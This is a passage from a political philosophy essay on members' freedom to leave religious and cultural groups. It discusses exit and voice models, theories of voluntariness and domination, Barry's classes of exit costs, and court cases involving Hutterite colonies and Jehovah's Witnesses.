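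The economist Albert Hirschman had studied the same relationship in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called it *exit* when a customer who dislikes a firm's product buys from another firm, and *voice* when the customer complains to get the product improved. He thought leaving a family, tribe, church or state was ordinarily unthinkable. Later writers applied the idea to such groups anyway, and Zucker reports the common objection that a culture is not a commodity and its members are not customers. This is true, but leaders who want to keep their members still have to consider what those members could get elsewhere.

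#### A small example

Suppose life in the commune would be worth 100 to the member if the elders took nothing from her, and life in the town would be worth 70. "Taking" here includes unpaid work, obedience and anything else that benefits the elders at her expense. If she would lose 10 by leaving, she would end up with 60, so the elders could take up to 40 before she would be better off leaving. If she would lose 60, she would end up with only 10, and they could take up to 90. The elders could take more in the second case only because she would lose more by leaving.

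Easy exit therefore helps her even if she never uses it. Elders who want her to stay must let her keep at least 60 when exit is easy, but only 10 when it is hard. She stays in both cases if they respect these limits, which supports Fagan's warning against judging a group only by who leaves.

To add voice to the example, we need some idea of what members could gain by organising. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach (2006) assumes that members and leaders divide a total of 1, with members getting *x* and leaders getting 1 − *x*. If the members leave, they get *a* and the leaders get *b*. He assumes that *a* + *b* is less than 1, so both sides always prefer some division to the members leaving.

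If the members have not organised, the leaders make a single offer of *x* = *a*, just enough to keep people from leaving. If the members have organised, the two sides bargain and split the gain from staying together equally, so the members get *x* = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. Organising lowers the members' payoff by *w*, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is less than the difference between the two values of *x*, (1 − *a* − *b*)/2.

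In the commune, the elders and the women divide 100, and we assume for now that the elders get nothing if the women leave. All the women are in the same position.

| For each woman | Leaving costs 10 | Leaving costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| What she has if she leaves | 60 | 10 |
| The most the elders can take if she acts alone | 40 | 90 |
| What she keeps if the women bargain together | 80 | 55 |
| Gain from bargaining, before the cost of organising | 20 | 45 |

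If organising reduces each woman's payoff by 15, the women will organise whether exit is easy or hard. They end up with 65 when exit is easy and 40 when it is hard. A good alternative makes their voice more effective. If organising reduces the payoff by 30, they will do it only when exit is hard, which leaves them with 25. When exit is easy, they will keep quiet and have 60. So easy exit can make members less likely to speak up and still leave them much better off.

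Gehlbach helps to settle a dispute about whether exit strengthens or weakens voice by arguing that exit strengthens members who have already organised but reduces the incentive to organise in the first place. *Effective Voice* (2020) describes online communities as relying on exit and offering little effective voice, which is roughly what one would expect where people can leave with a click.

Hirschman thought that loyalty would keep members from leaving and so encourage them to speak up. Gehlbach finds that loyalty may not help them much. If it only makes leaving more painful, the elders can take more from a loyal woman than from an indifferent one. If it makes her more willing to sit through meetings and argue, speaking up becomes easier and she can end up better off. The commune member's love for her home might have either effect.

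#### Whose exit protects whom?

The example assumes that the women are all alike. Suppose instead that the member would lose 60 by leaving, but her brother, the lorry driver, would lose only 10. If the elders must apply the same rules to everyone and want to keep them both, they can take no more than 40 from either. His ability to leave then protects her too. But if the elders can set different rules for men and women, they can take 40 from him and 90 from her.

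Gehlbach acknowledges that his model leaves out differences between members, including a leader's ability to offer them different terms. This omission matters a great deal for Okin's argument, because the groups she criticises have different rules for men and women, and men's ability to leave may do little for the women in them.

The elders may also lose less when a woman leaves than the example assumes. If they could easily replace her and would still have 30 after she left, women who could leave easily could bargain for only 65, barely more than the 60 they would get by staying quiet. Leaders who are glad to see doubters go, as Reitman describes, have even less reason to bargain. Being able to leave still protects a woman against such leaders, but it won't lead them to reform the group.

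*An Organizational Coase Theorem* concludes from similar reasoning that as leaving an organisation becomes easier, people can rely more on individual choice, and the organisation has less need of constitutional limits on what it may decide for them. This also supports Green, because it implies that members most need rights inside a group when leaving it is hardest.

### When the critics leave

The threat to leave can help the people who stay, but actual departures can hurt them. In Hirschman's example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children to a private school, and they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively.

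The same can happen in a commune. Suppose that 45 of its 100 adults want to admit women to the assembly, and the 15 who feel most strongly about it leave. That leaves 30 supporters among 85 adults, so their share drops from 45 to about 35 per cent. They have also lost the people most willing to argue with the elders.

Leaders may therefore be happy to let members leave. In Gehlbach's model, leaders always gain by making it harder for members to organise, but not always by making it harder to leave, because easy exit forces leaders to offer more but also keeps members quiet. East Germany's government suppressed protest and generally restricted emigration, but it encouraged some of its loudest opponents to move to the West, much as a church does when it expels its reformers.

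In 1989, however, exit and voice both increased in East Germany. Tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary after it opened its border with the West, and many of those who stayed protested in the streets. Gehlbach suggests that protest had come to seem less dangerous because the Soviet Union had not intervened when Poland and Hungary reformed. The departures may also have shown people that the state was weaker, and their neighbours unhappier, than they had thought. He cites a study by Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim, who found that protest increased as emigration rose in places where few people left, but decreased as emigration rose where many did.

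We should be careful about applying this to a religious commune, which is not a police state. But a few departures can probably encourage the critics who remain, and many departures probably leave too few critics to have any influence. This is a reason to protect critics who choose to stay, since otherwise the elders can get rid of them one at a time. It doesn't justify making it harder to leave, because it would be wrong to keep an unhappy woman in the commune for the sake of complaints that might be useful to her neighbours.

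### Who may impose reform?

If members cannot change a group's rules from inside, the state could change the rules for them. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, objects that this can itself be unjust when the state has been oppressing the group. He counts a group as oppressed if its members, because they belong to it, suffer violations of their basic rights, severely reduced economic opportunities or considerable discrimination by public and economic institutions. This treatment must also be unlikely to end unless the state acts.

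Spinner-Halev compares two reforms of family law in Israel. He thinks it is harder to justify a mostly Jewish legislature rewriting the family law of the Muslim minority, even if the new law treats women better, than the state reducing the power of Jewish religious leaders over marriage and divorce among Jews. In his view, justice requires equal rights for Muslim women, but it also requires an oppressor to let the oppressed community set its own internal rules. When these requirements conflict, he often gives more weight to the second. He applies this argument to Muslims in India and to Native Americans, but not to conservative Protestants in the United States, who have no comparable history of oppression.

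He also warns that imposed reform can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Something like this happened in India after 1985, when the Supreme Court ordered a man to support Shah Bano, his elderly Muslim ex-wife, and criticised the country's failure to adopt a common civil code. Many Muslims saw the judgment as an attack by the Hindu majority. Shah Bano herself renounced the award, and in 1986 Parliament passed a law that weakened divorced Muslim women's claims to support.

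Spinner-Halev thinks the state should improve the position of women across the country and encourage the community to reform its own law. He admits that this is worse than protecting each woman's rights directly. But a state that leaves reform to "the community" usually leaves it to the men who run the community. Muslim women in India belong to the oppressed group too, and they may reasonably ask why they should wait for equal treatment because the government has also wronged their husbands.

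The state may also have created the rule it is now reluctant to interfere with. Zucker describes how Canada's Indian Act of 1869 took Indian status from women who married men without it, and set up band councils that only men could elect. Parliament abolished the marriage rule in 1985, but some of the women and their descendants still lack status and its benefits. Green mentions evidence in a 1995 case that this law, rather than Indigenous custom, had excluded the women.

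Spinner-Halev's objection is much weaker here, because a state that repeals its own unjust rule is not imposing a foreign value, as a Jewish legislature would be if it rewrote Muslim law. Even so, some bands challenged the 1985 change in court, arguing that they had the right to decide their own membership.

#### Between prison and the open door

Zucker thinks that neither state intervention nor exit suits most minority women. She points out that sending a woman's husband or father to prison may leave her poorer and more isolated. She also objects that both remedies treat the state as a bystander, although it has often helped to cause the problem.

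Zucker proposes *gradational exit*, a range of options between submitting to everything and leaving altogether. A woman might withdraw from one practice or one part of community life and keep the rest. The state would first have to remove the obstacles it has created, such as discrimination that keeps minority women from getting welfare payments or legal aid. A wife with a lawyer and an income can leave a bad marriage without having to leave her religion. Zucker's approach is broader than Shachar's because it doesn't require the group to have courts or any other legal authority.

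Zucker is also sceptical of theories that leave reform to discussion inside the group. The obstacles that keep a woman from leaving, such as poverty and fear of her relatives, often also keep her from speaking up. She cites the political theorist Gurpreet Mahajan on India's Parsis, who made their family law fairer to women. Liberal men led the reform and Parsi women took no part in it, so the result depended on the good will of men, though the women may have been glad of it.

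### May a group refuse to listen?

Gradational exit works only if the group lets a woman refuse one practice and remain a member. The elders may tell her to obey all the commune's rules or leave, and a toleration liberal will say they are entitled to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a right to exclude and a right to organisational autonomy alongside the right to exit, and a law that guaranteed every member a voice would limit the first two. *Entrance, Voice, and Exit* (2002) reaches a similar conclusion about American law, in which constitutional norms protect an association's freedom to govern itself.

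This objection is serious because a court that gave Catholic women a vote on who may become a priest would be deciding what kind of church Catholics may have. Kukathas's argument from conscience would then fully apply.

But leaders and members may disagree about what the association stands for. James Dale joined the Cub Scouts at eight, became an Eagle Scout at eighteen and later served as an assistant scoutmaster in New Jersey. The Boy Scouts of America revoked his membership after a newspaper article revealed that he was gay. He sued under the state's anti-discrimination law, and the US Supreme Court ruled for the Scouts because it accepted that opposing homosexuality was part of their message.

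Phillips draws on the legal scholar Madhavi Sunder, who objects that Scouts held a range of views on the subject and that the Court simply adopted the leaders' view. Sunder is right that freedom of association belongs to dissenting members as well as to leaders, but it is less clear what the Court should have done. If judges decided which members had the better account of scouting, they would be running the association themselves. But if they always deferred to the leaders, dissenters could stay only as long as the leaders allowed it.

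A guarantee of fair procedure avoids some of this difficulty. Oza, in *Voluntary Associations and the Rule of Law*, explains that private law already requires unions, political parties and clubs to follow fair procedures when they make decisions that affect their members' rights. A club that wants to expel a member may have to give her its reasons and hear her answer. This requirement leaves the club free to decide what it believes, and it interferes with freedom of association much less than a guaranteed vote would.

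Such a rule would stop the elders from throwing the commune member out overnight for asking to join the assembly, but she would still have no vote. The case for giving her one is stronger on housing, work and schooling than on prayer, because on the first three the assembly acts as her landlord, her employer and something close to her local government. Liberal states regulate landlords, employers and local governments without telling anyone how to worship. On religious questions, she would have to persuade the others, and the elders would have more reason to listen if they knew she could afford to leave.

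## Does a high cost take away the freedom to leave?

Everyone in this debate accepts that leaving a group can cost a member a great deal, but they disagree about how the cost affects her freedom to leave. Kukathas thinks she is still free to leave even if the cost makes leaving not worthwhile. His critics think that a high enough cost can make her free in name only.

In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas supports his view with an example about pay, which Baccarini and Perhat discuss. An employer raises a worker's wage so that she will not resign. The raise increases her cost of leaving because she now has more to lose, but it would be absurd to say that the employer has done anything wrong. She also seems no less free to resign than she was before the raise.

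The example shows that a person can have more to lose without being less free. But the raise leaves her other options unchanged. The example doesn't cover someone with no other firm to go to, which is the case that people who worry about exit costs usually have in mind.

### A large loss and a bad alternative

Joel, the first of two invented members of the same sect, manages its furniture workshop. The sect pays him well, lends him a large house and seats him near the front in church. He is a trained bookkeeper, and a firm in the nearest city has offered him a job at half his present salary. If he left, he would lose the house, half his income, his standing and most of his friends, but he could rent a decent flat and make new friends.

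Ruth is a widow of sixty who cannot read. She scrubs the church floors in return for two meals a day and a bed behind the kitchen, and hardly anyone talks to her. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but if she left, nobody in the city would hire her, the state would pay her no pension, and she would soon be begging.

Suppose we rate Joel's life in the sect at 100 and his life in the city at 60, and Ruth's at 20 and 10. Suppose also that nobody should have to accept a life below 30. Joel would lose 40 by leaving, four times as much as Ruth, but he would end up with twice the acceptable minimum, while she would have a third of it. If the sect raised Joel's salary and his life there went up to 130, he would lose 70 by leaving, but his life in the city would still be at 60. The size of a loss can therefore change without affecting the quality of the alternative, as it does with Kukathas's employer.

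Ruth's loss can still be called small, even though two meals matter more to her than a large house does to Joel. They matter so much because she would go hungry without them, which is a fact about her alternative.

Kukathas would count both Joel and Ruth as free to leave. Baccarini and Perhat challenge this kind of judgment with their second version of Meliha, who knows about better communities but lacks the skills to live in one and would probably die on the way there. They accept that every choice has costs, but they object that all her prospects outside are miserable and that her own community's policies have made them so.

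They also compare the freedom Kukathas leaves Meliha to Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that even a prisoner is free, because he can choose how to respond to his imprisonment. The comparison is a little unfair, since Kukathas does distinguish a woman behind a locked gate from a woman behind an open one, though the open gate is of very little use to Meliha.

### Cohen: forced to stay

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen asked in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983) whether workers are forced to sell their labour. On his definition, a person is forced to do something when she has no reasonable or acceptable alternative. A worker can therefore be forced to sell her labour even though she could beg or starve instead. By this definition, Ruth is forced to stay in the sect and Joel is not, although Joel would lose more by leaving.

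Cohen also held that people remain free to do what they are forced to do, because nothing prevents them from doing it. They lack the freedom to do otherwise. Ruth is therefore free to stay but not free to leave, which contradicts Kukathas.

A libertarian might answer that nobody is forcing Ruth, since the elders may stop feeding a woman who has left and the people of the city may decline to hire her. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. Cohen replied that, by this reasoning, a justly imprisoned man is not forced to be in prison. This reply is convincing. Even if the elders are within their rights and so have not wronged Ruth, she may still be unable to leave.

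Cohen used another example to show that people can be individually free but collectively unfree. Ten people are in a locked room with a single key, which will let out only the first person to use it. Any of them can leave, but only if none of the others has already done so. People who want to leave a group are often in a similar position. Suppose forty women in the sect are as poor as Ruth, and a charity in the city has one spare bed. Any one of them could leave safely, but the other thirty-nine would then have nowhere to go. If a defender of the sect points to the one who left, that is very little evidence that the rest are free to leave.

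### Olsaretti: free to leave, but staying non-voluntarily

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti would judge Ruth's case much as Cohen does but describe it differently. She says that a person is free to do something if nobody prevents them, and that whether they choose it voluntarily is a separate question. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells her two examples of this distinction. Daisy wants to leave her city and nobody prevents her, but she stays because she would die in the surrounding desert. She is free to leave, but stays non-voluntarily. Wendy is not free to leave her city, because it is behind a fence that nobody can get through, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

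On Olsaretti's definition, a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard, probably one of well-being. Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that lacking an acceptable alternative does not make a choice non-voluntary unless the person chooses for that reason. Ruth stays non-voluntarily if she stays only because she would starve outside, but voluntarily if she is devout and would stay even if the city offered her a flat and a pension. Nobody could tell from her behaviour which reason she has for staying, and she might not know herself until she was offered an acceptable alternative.

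Joel stays voluntarily, even if he finds the decision painful, because he has an acceptable life to go to. Colburn argues that we should judge each option on its own merits, so an option does not become unacceptable just because another is much better. Olsaretti can therefore agree with everything Kukathas says about the employer and still deny that Ruth stays voluntarily.

#### What the member believes

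Colburn points out that a person's beliefs can make her choice non-voluntary even when they are false. Hilda, a bank manager, opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could have refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. Grace, who manages another bank, acts voluntarily when she opens the safe for a robber because she dislikes her employers. She thinks his gun is empty, although it is loaded.

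A young woman who stays because the elders have convinced her that the city lets strangers starve is in Hilda's position, even if three cafés there are hiring. She needs accurate information more than she needs money. But a member cannot make an option unacceptable just by having expensive tastes. In Colburn's example, a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still drinks it voluntarily. Likewise, Joel cannot say that he has to stay because no flat could satisfy him.

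It is harder to say whether religious beliefs can make staying non-voluntary. Colburn argues that only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own, should make a choice non-voluntary. Otherwise, a swimmer who rescues a drowning baby because no other course is morally acceptable would be acting non-voluntarily, which seems wrong. On this view, a member who stays because she thinks leaving would be a sin stays voluntarily. Olsaretti disagrees in her reply to Colburn, *The Concept of Voluntariness*, and would let the moral character of the options count. She accepts his point about beliefs but asks whether every kind of belief should matter.

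A member who stays because she is afraid of hell fears a far worse harm to herself than Hilda did. If her belief counts in the way Hilda's does, many sincere believers belong to their churches non-voluntarily, and a liberal state can hardly correct them by announcing that hell does not exist. It would be better to leave such beliefs out, at least where nobody has deliberately deceived the believer, and ask what would happen to her in this world if she left.

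#### Losses that follow a person out

Colburn's mention of other people's well-being matters for the commune member. If a hospital kitchen would hire her, she could support herself in the town. But if leaving meant that her children would grow up without her, she would suffer a very large loss, and her life in the town would also be worse because she would miss them every day. A person can easily lose a valuable house or a high salary and still have a good alternative, but this is much harder when she loses her children. The commune member's alternative might therefore be unacceptable even with a job and a comfortable flat, and Olsaretti could then say that she stays non-voluntarily.

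#### What follows if she stays non-voluntarily

Olsaretti cares about voluntariness mainly because she thinks we may hold people responsible for their choices only if those choices are voluntary. The elders therefore cannot answer Ruth's complaints by saying that she chose to stay, though they might be able to answer Joel this way.

It is less clear that anybody owes Ruth a better alternative. Bornschein argues that a libertarian could accept Olsaretti's definition and still reject her case for regulation and a safety net. On the libertarian's view, letting a person starve may be reprehensible, but it does not interfere with her, whereas taxing somebody else to feed her interferes with the taxpayer. He adds that if the law refused to enforce any bargain people made out of need, the very poor would find it harder to escape poverty. The same problem would arise in the sect, because if a court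 simply cancelled the arrangement by which Ruth works for her bed, she would lose the bed.

Olsaretti's answer to another critic, Gordon Barnes, is more helpful. Barnes imagines a guide in the desert who offers to let a lost traveller follow him out. The traveller has no alternative, but the guide does him no injustice. Olsaretti agrees, but says it would be different if the guide refused to help unless the traveller signed a contract to work for him for ten years at subsistence wages. The guide would then be using the traveller's need to force terms on him.

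Bornschein doubts that even the second guide helps to force the traveller's choice, since the guide didn't cause the traveller to get lost. The elders may have less of an excuse than the guide. If they took in a starving stranger and asked her to help in the kitchen, they would resemble the first guide. But if Ruth grew up in the sect and the elders decided that girls need not learn to read, they are partly to blame for her having nowhere to go. They then have duties to repair some of the damage and not to take advantage of it.

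### The republican account: power that nobody has to use

Republicans in political theory think that a person is unfree if she lives under someone else's arbitrary power. Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, quotes a definition by Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican. One person dominates another if he has "the capacity to interfere with impunity and at will" in some of her choices, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree, because the master could choose to mistreat him at any time.

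The republican account differs from Olsaretti's when a member is content. Suppose Ruth is devout and would stay whatever the city offered, and the elders have always treated her well. Olsaretti would say she stays voluntarily. A republican would still object that the elders could halve her meals next week and she would have to put up with it.

A strict rule need not involve domination. In another of Pettit's examples, a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. If she refuses to hand it over at once, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his own instructions. A monk might similarly ask his abbot to hold him to a fast. Much religious discipline therefore does not count as domination, provided that the person under it can still change his instructions.

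Taylor thinks republican theorists have relied too much on giving people a say and too little on helping them leave. If a husband knows his wife can afford to divorce him, he has a reason to treat her better, so she may never need to leave. The option of divorce can protect her fully only if the law allows it, she can afford it, and her husband would lose something if she left.

Joel could live acceptably outside the sect, and the sect would lose a good manager, so the elders have to be fairly careful with him. They still have some power over him, because he would put up with a good deal before giving up the house. As in the earlier bargaining example, the more a member would lose by leaving, the more leaders can take from her before she goes. The size of the loss therefore matters more to a republican than to Olsaretti, for whom it is enough that Joel has an acceptable alternative.

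But the size of the loss alone is a poor measure of domination, since by that measure Joel would seem more dominated than Ruth. Ruth may have so little to lose because the elders have already taken nearly everything that made her life in the sect better than begging. A low exit cost can mean that a member is independent or that her group has left her with almost nothing. To tell which, we have to look at the life she would have outside.

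Taylor accepts Hirschman's point that those left behind can suffer if only people like Joel can afford to leave, but he argues that Ruth will be safer once she can afford to leave too. He concludes that the state should help people leave by funding refuges, job training, relocation vouchers and perhaps a basic income.

Taylor is much more reluctant to have officials regulate relationships from inside than to have them fund exit, because regulating would give them arbitrary power. Kukathas also fears officials' power, but he would not agree that members have a right to help with leaving. Taylor admits that the taxes and benefits his plan requires also give officials power, so he can claim only that funding exit is usually the safer policy.

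### Could people bind themselves to a harsh society?

If the trouble with staying is that people have too little choice, a harsh society might be legitimate when everyone has plenty. Michael Otsuka, whose rival version of the archipelago came up earlier, defends this conclusion in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003). Bertram (2004), in *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, describes Otsuka's imagined setting as a huge archipelago with more good islands than anyone needs and fast, cheap travel between them. Anyone who dislikes every existing society can settle an empty island as a state of one.

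Otsuka imagines a landowner who invites people to join a society modelled on the court at Versailles. A fair lottery first decides whether each newcomer will be the Duc d'Orléans or a peasant who doffs his cap. Otsuka thinks the losers must accept the result, since they knew the odds and had good alternatives. He says the same of people who freely join a strict theocracy.

Bertram objects that the law already limits what people can bind themselves to. Bankruptcy releases people from debts they could never repay, and divorce from marriages they should not have entered. On Otsuka's view, a theocracy could legitimately punish a man for apostasy if he joined it in his youth and later lost his faith, because he had agreed to the law against it. Bertram thinks people have certain core interests, including religious freedom, that no state may violate, however they came to live under it.

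Otsuka replied in the comments below Bertram's post that liberals let young adults smoke and ride motorcycles, although both can do lasting harm, so they can't object to permanent commitments just because they can do such harm. He supports a right to divorce in the actual world because it protects people who married from a position of weakness. In a society of equals, he would allow marriages that neither partner could ever leave. He would require better-informed consent to these than to ordinary marriages, and teenagers who thought their love was eternal probably couldn't give it.

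Bertram was not persuaded, and he has the better argument. He pointed out that even the richest and least vulnerable people misjudge their future feelings, so equality would not remove this reason for divorce. The comparison with smoking also fails. Liberals let people smoke, but no liberal court would order a man to keep smoking because he had promised to at twenty. A promise to keep a religion is even stranger, because the theocracy could force the man to attend worship but, as Locke said, force could not make him believe.

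Kukathas would side with Bertram on this point, because he thinks the right to leave is inalienable. Although he tolerates much of what groups do to their members, he would let the apostate leave, while Otsuka would not require the apostate's society to release him.

Otsuka's argument gives existing groups very little support. When another commenter objected that people who leave lose their friends and contacts, Otsuka answered that his thought experiment includes full compensation for every cost of leaving, even for broken social ties. He derives this from Locke's condition that people who take land must leave "enough and as good" for others. Nobody would compensate Joel or Ruth, so the sect cannot use Otsuka's argument to justify how it treats either of them. Olsaretti would be satisfied if Joel had an acceptable alternative, but Otsuka's argument also requires somebody to compensate him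 for what he lost, which no sum of money could do for a mother who had lost her children.

### Words and obligations

Much of the disagreement about Ruth is over the word "free". Cohen says that she is not free to leave, Olsaretti that she is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily, and Kukathas that she is free but faces a hard choice. None of them disputes that the gate is open or that she would go hungry outside it. Kukathas could adopt Olsaretti's vocabulary without giving up his claim that the size of the cost does not affect the freedom to leave.

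His narrow sense of the word is worth keeping, because locking people in is a separate wrong from leaving them with nowhere to go. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, imagines a vast country called Macroland that lets nobody out, in a world where all the other countries are tiny. The ban deprives its citizens of few opportunities, but it still seems to wrong them. Sharp is writing about states, and he notes that a person can leave a state without leaving her social group, but the point also applies to a group that locks its members in. Such a group would wrong Wendy, who wants to stay, as well as Joel and Ruth.

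The remaining dispute is about what a group may do because its members stay, and what other people owe to members for whom leaving would be too great a hardship. Sharp argues, against the idea that residents consent to their state, that consent counts only if refusing it would not be "extremely detrimental". If he is right, the elders cannot treat Ruth's staying as agreement to their rules. Kukathas asks only for her acquiescence, but a starving woman's acquiescence is very weak evidence that she accepts the rules, so he would need some other reason for letting the elders impose them on her.

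Joel and Ruth also need different kinds of help. The state could give Ruth an acceptable alternative by providing a pension and a room in the city, without changing anything in the sect. These would do little for Joel, who already has a job and a flat to go to. To reduce his loss, somebody would have to make the sect pay him for the years he spent building up its workshop, or stop the elders from telling his friends to shun him. Whether anyone may do either depends on where the cost comes from, and the political theorist Brian Barry classifies exit costs in this way.

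## Which exit costs may a group impose?

Brian Barry thought that a liberal state should try to keep the cost of leaving a group from becoming excessive, but that it could rightly act on only part of that cost. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he divided exit costs into three classes:

- *Intrinsic costs* are losses of something that only the group can provide, so no state can remove them.
- *Associative costs* arise when other people use their own freedom not to associate with the person who has left.
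- *External costs* are losses that a group should not be able to impose, so the state may prevent them or make the group pay.

Suppose a Catholic who works in a shoe factory publicly renounces his faith. He can no longer take communion, which is an intrinsic cost. Other parishioners stop inviting him to dinner, which is an associative cost. If the factory owner then sacks him at the priest's request, he suffers an external cost, because his faith does not affect how well he makes shoes.

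The division fits Barry's general view of citizenship. Mitnick explains in *Liberalism and Membership* that Barry wants a single citizenship status, with the same legal and political rights for everyone, and so denies that justice requires exempting religious groups from general laws. A church may do what any private citizens may do together, such as choosing their friends, but it has no special power over anyone's job or savings. Mitnick objects that Barry's theory restricts people's freedom to associate too much. He may be right about exemptions, but Barry leaves groups a good deal of freedom on exit, since he protects nearly everything their members do by simply avoiding someone.

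### The commune member's losses

Some of what the commune member would lose is easy to classify, and some is not.

| What she would lose | Barry's class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worship with the commune and, if she still believes, her hope of salvation | Intrinsic | Only the commune can offer them |
| The company of her sister and friends | Associative | They may choose whom they see |
| Her home and any return on about twenty years of work | Probably external | Her work helped to build up what the commune keeps |
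| Daily life with her children | Unclear | It depends on who separates them |

The commune still has whatever the member's work added to its land and buildings, though she received only her keep. The elders would say that she cannot lose the house or anything else because she never owned any of it. That would be a good answer to a cook who had drawn wages for twenty years and spent them, but not to someone who was never paid wages.

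Losing her children does not fit any one class of cost. If the elders hid them from her, they would impose a serious external cost. If a family court decided that the children should live with their father, the loss would come from the court's judgment about their interests, not from the commune. A sixteen-year-old son might also refuse to see her. That would be an associative cost if he had made up his own mind, but it would be harder to classify if his teachers had told him that his mother was damned.

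Barry's classes also leave out Ruth's lack of schooling. They cover what a member gives up by leaving, and Ruth, a widow who cannot read, has no schooling to give up. The classes are therefore more useful for Joel, the well-paid workshop manager, than for her. Even if a state removed every external cost, Ruth would still have to beg, because nobody outside would hire her.

### Barry's remedies

Barry would act on external costs but not on intrinsic or associative ones, even when those are very painful. If a church organises an economic boycott of a former member, he would have the church compensate that person for the damage. Suppose Joel opens a furniture shop in the city and half his customers belong to the sect. When the elders tell them to buy elsewhere, he loses half his trade. A court could hardly order the customers to come back, but it could make the sect compensate him for the year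 or two he needs to find new ones. The customers would remain free to shop where they liked, and the elders would have to consider whether the boycott was worth the compensation.

Barry also wants groups to follow a fair procedure when they expel someone. An expelled member faces much the same costs as someone who chooses to leave. If her home or livelihood depends on her membership, the group should tell her what she has done wrong and hear her answer before expelling her.

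### Shunning, and where the classes overlap

Jacob Levy objects that Barry's classes of exit costs overlap, as does Steven Mazie, who has written about exit among the Amish. The best test of this objection is shunning, in which members refuse to talk, eat or do business with anyone who has left or been expelled.

Shunning is an associative cost when people decide for themselves to avoid someone who has left, just as a woman may decide whether to have her sister to dinner. But groups that practise shunning usually also require it of their members. Suppose the commune member has twenty close relatives and friends. If she left, eight would avoid her because they think it right. The other twelve would gladly meet her for lunch in the town, but the elders expel anyone who does. Only the eight are using their freedom not to associate with her, since the others would give her up under threat of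 expulsion.

The elders can object to calling the loss of the twelve an external cost, on the grounds that a religious group may decide who belongs to it. They can argue that if the group may expel a member for working on the Sabbath, it may also expel one for eating with an apostate. Liberals usually permit each of these steps, and together they result in her losing twelve people she loves.

But the elders' threat works only because the twelve would also lose a great deal if expelled. If each could leave with some savings and a place to live, more of them might risk the lunch. So a state that limits external costs may also weaken an order to shun, without telling anyone whom to talk to. This is a good reason to keep Barry's classes even though they overlap.

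Intrinsic and associative costs overlap too. In many religions, eating together, singing together and visiting the sick are a large part of what the religion offers, so a believer who loses her friends' company also loses much of her religious life. This overlap matters less in practice, because Barry thinks the state should leave both kinds of cost alone.

The overlap between associative and external costs matters because the state's right to act depends on which kind a cost is. In *Highwood Congregation v. Wall* (2018), Randy Wall, a Calgary estate agent, complained that his congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses had expelled him unfairly. About half of his clients were Witnesses, and they stopped dealing with him. Barry would compensate him for a boycott that the congregation had organised, but a client who no longer wants to spend time with an expelled man is also choosing her own company.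 The Supreme Court of Canada did not have to decide which kind of cost this was. It held that courts may review a religious group's membership decisions only where a legal right, such as one in contract or property, is at stake, and Wall had no legal right to keep his clients.

### The Hutterite cases

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether two former members of a Hutterite colony could claim a share of its property. The Interlake colony in Manitoba had expelled the men after they joined another church, the Radio Church of God. They had lived and worked among Hutterites all their lives. The colony relied on its articles of association, under which it owned everything and members who left or were expelled could claim nothing.

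The court's majority sided with the colony. Justice Ritchie reasoned that Hutterites do not separate farming from worship, so the colony was more than a business and its property rules were part of the religion. He also reasoned that the men had accepted those rules. Justice Pigeon dissented. He thought that freedom of religion includes each person's freedom to change religion. In his view, the colony's rules made this almost impossible for people who had grown up there, since they would have to give up everything, including the clothes they were wearing.

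The majority's decision fits the formal reading of the right of exit. On that reading, the men were free to leave because nobody had locked them in, even if they could take nothing with them. Pigeon was closer to the substantive reading, because he asked whether a man with nothing could use that freedom.

The case also raises a difficulty for Barry. If common property is part of the Hutterite faith, the colony can argue that losing one's share of it is an intrinsic cost, like losing communion. A sect could then protect almost any penalty by making it a doctrine. But Barry has a good reply, because he defines intrinsic costs as those that no state can remove. A judge cannot give an expelled man back his place in the congregation, but she can order the colony to pay him, whatever its beliefs.

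It is less clear how much the colony should pay. Suppose it has a hundred members and owns land and buildings worth $5 million. An equal share would be $50,000. If thirty members left over a few years, the colony would owe them $1.5 million and might have to sell its fields, which would badly hurt the members who stayed. The few thousand dollars that Spinner-Halev suggested would avoid this, but would be little compensation for someone who had worked there for forty years.

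#### A fair hearing

In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), the same court ruled for Daniel Hofer, a Hutterite who had quarrelled with his colony over the patent on a hog feeder that he believed he had invented. When he refused to accept the colony's punishment, the members voted to expel him. The colony then asked the courts to make him leave its land.

The court first held that it could hear this dispute about church membership because Hofer's right to stay in his home depended on whether he was still a member. It then held that the expulsion was invalid because the colony had not told him that the meeting would consider expelling him, and so had not given him a proper chance to answer.

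This is Barry's second remedy. It protects members without interfering in their beliefs, but only against hasty or secretive expulsions. The colony remained free to call a proper meeting, hear Hofer out and expel him again, and under the 1970 ruling he would still have had no claim to its property. A member who chose to leave would gain nothing from the decision. It therefore does little to secure the right of exit on either reading, and is more useful to a member who wants to stay.

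*Wall* later showed how narrow this protection is. Daniel Hofer could get a court hearing because he lived on the colony's land. Randy Wall could not, because he lived in his own house, even though the congregation's decision had damaged his family life and income.

Norway has been more willing to hear such cases. The Supreme Court of Norway's *Decision on exclusion from Jehovah's Witnesses is not set aside* (2022) concerned a woman whose congregation expelled her for sexual immorality after another member performed oral sex on her while she was asleep. The court agreed to consider the case partly because the expulsion mattered so much to her welfare, but it let the expulsion stand. The case shows that a court willing to hear a member's complaint may still let a religious group apply its own idea of wrongdoing, even when most readers will find the group's judgment appalling.

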